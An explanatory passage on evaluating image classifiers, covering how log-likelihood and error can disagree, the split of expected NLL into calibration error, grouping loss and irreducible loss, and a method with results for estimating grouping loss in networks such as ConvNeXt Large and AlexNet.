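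Even for prediction, a better log-likelihood doesn't guarantee better results on another measure. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two models to 100,000 points. One had the right average but the wrong shape of noise, and the other had the right shape of noise but the wrong average. The second had the better test log-likelihood, −1.389 against −1.420, but its typical prediction error was larger, 1.025 against 1.000. NLL and error rate can disagree in the same way, and the disagreement here persisted even with a large dataset and every parameter fitted by maximum likelihood.

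### How much loss a better model could remove

Some refinement error, the loss that no remapping of the outputs can remove, comes from real ambiguity in the images. The rest, called grouping loss, arises because the model gives the same output to images whose true class probabilities differ. For NLL, the full split is

expected NLL = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

grouping loss = average of Σₖ qₖ(x) ln(qₖ(x)/cₖ)

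irreducible loss = average of −Σₖ qₖ(x) ln qₖ(x)

Here qₖ(x) is the true probability of class k for image x, and cₖ is the frequency of class k among all images for which the model gives the same output as for x. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, for NLL, the grouping loss is the information about the label that is in the image but not in the model's output.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated for this group, but half the patients might be certain to have cancer while the other half have a risk of only 20%. The NLL would then be 0.673, of which 0.423 is grouping loss and 0.250 is irreducible loss. If every patient's true risk were 0.6, the NLL would also be 0.673, but no model could improve on it using the same information. The NLL alone doesn't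 distinguish the two cases.

Grouping loss is difficult to measure because nobody knows the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound:

1. Sort the test images into 15 bins by confidence.
2. In each bin, use half the images to find regions where the network's accuracy differs. A decision tree defines the regions from the numbers in the network's last hidden layer.
3. Measure the accuracy in each region on the other half of the images.
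4. Compute how much accuracy varies between regions, then subtract the variation due to chance and to the width of the bins.

For instance, if a network is right 60% of the time in one half of a bin and 80% in the other, the variance is 0.01. The method uses the one-sided Brier score and considers only whether the top class is correct. The table shows the estimates before recalibration, which can be slightly negative because the method subtracts the chance variation.

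| Network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.055 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| DenseNet-161 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| ResNet-152 | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| AlexNet | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

On renditions, the grouping loss estimate for ConvNeXt Large implies that accuracy in a region typically differs from accuracy in its whole bin by about 23 percentage points. Isotonic regression reduced this network's calibration error from 0.029 to almost zero, but the grouping loss estimate stayed about the same, at 0.060. Having looked at the images, the researchers think the regions partly separate realistic images from stylised ones. A recalibrated network can therefore still be overconfident on one style and underconfident on another.

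These networks could still be far from the best possible, even though their estimates on ordinary images are near zero. AlexNet, a much older network, got 43.5% of the ordinary images wrong, while ConvNeXt Large got 15.9% wrong. Among images on which AlexNet was equally confident, checking whether the two networks agree would often reveal whether AlexNet was right, so its true grouping loss must be well above zero. The estimate probably misses this loss because the regions depend on AlexNet's last hidden layer, which has already lost much of the information in the image. A high estimate does show that a network could be improved.

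The irreducible part of the uncertainty can change too, because, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out, it depends on what information the model receives. A 32-pixel picture may leave doubt about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and a sharper photograph of the same animal could remove that doubt.
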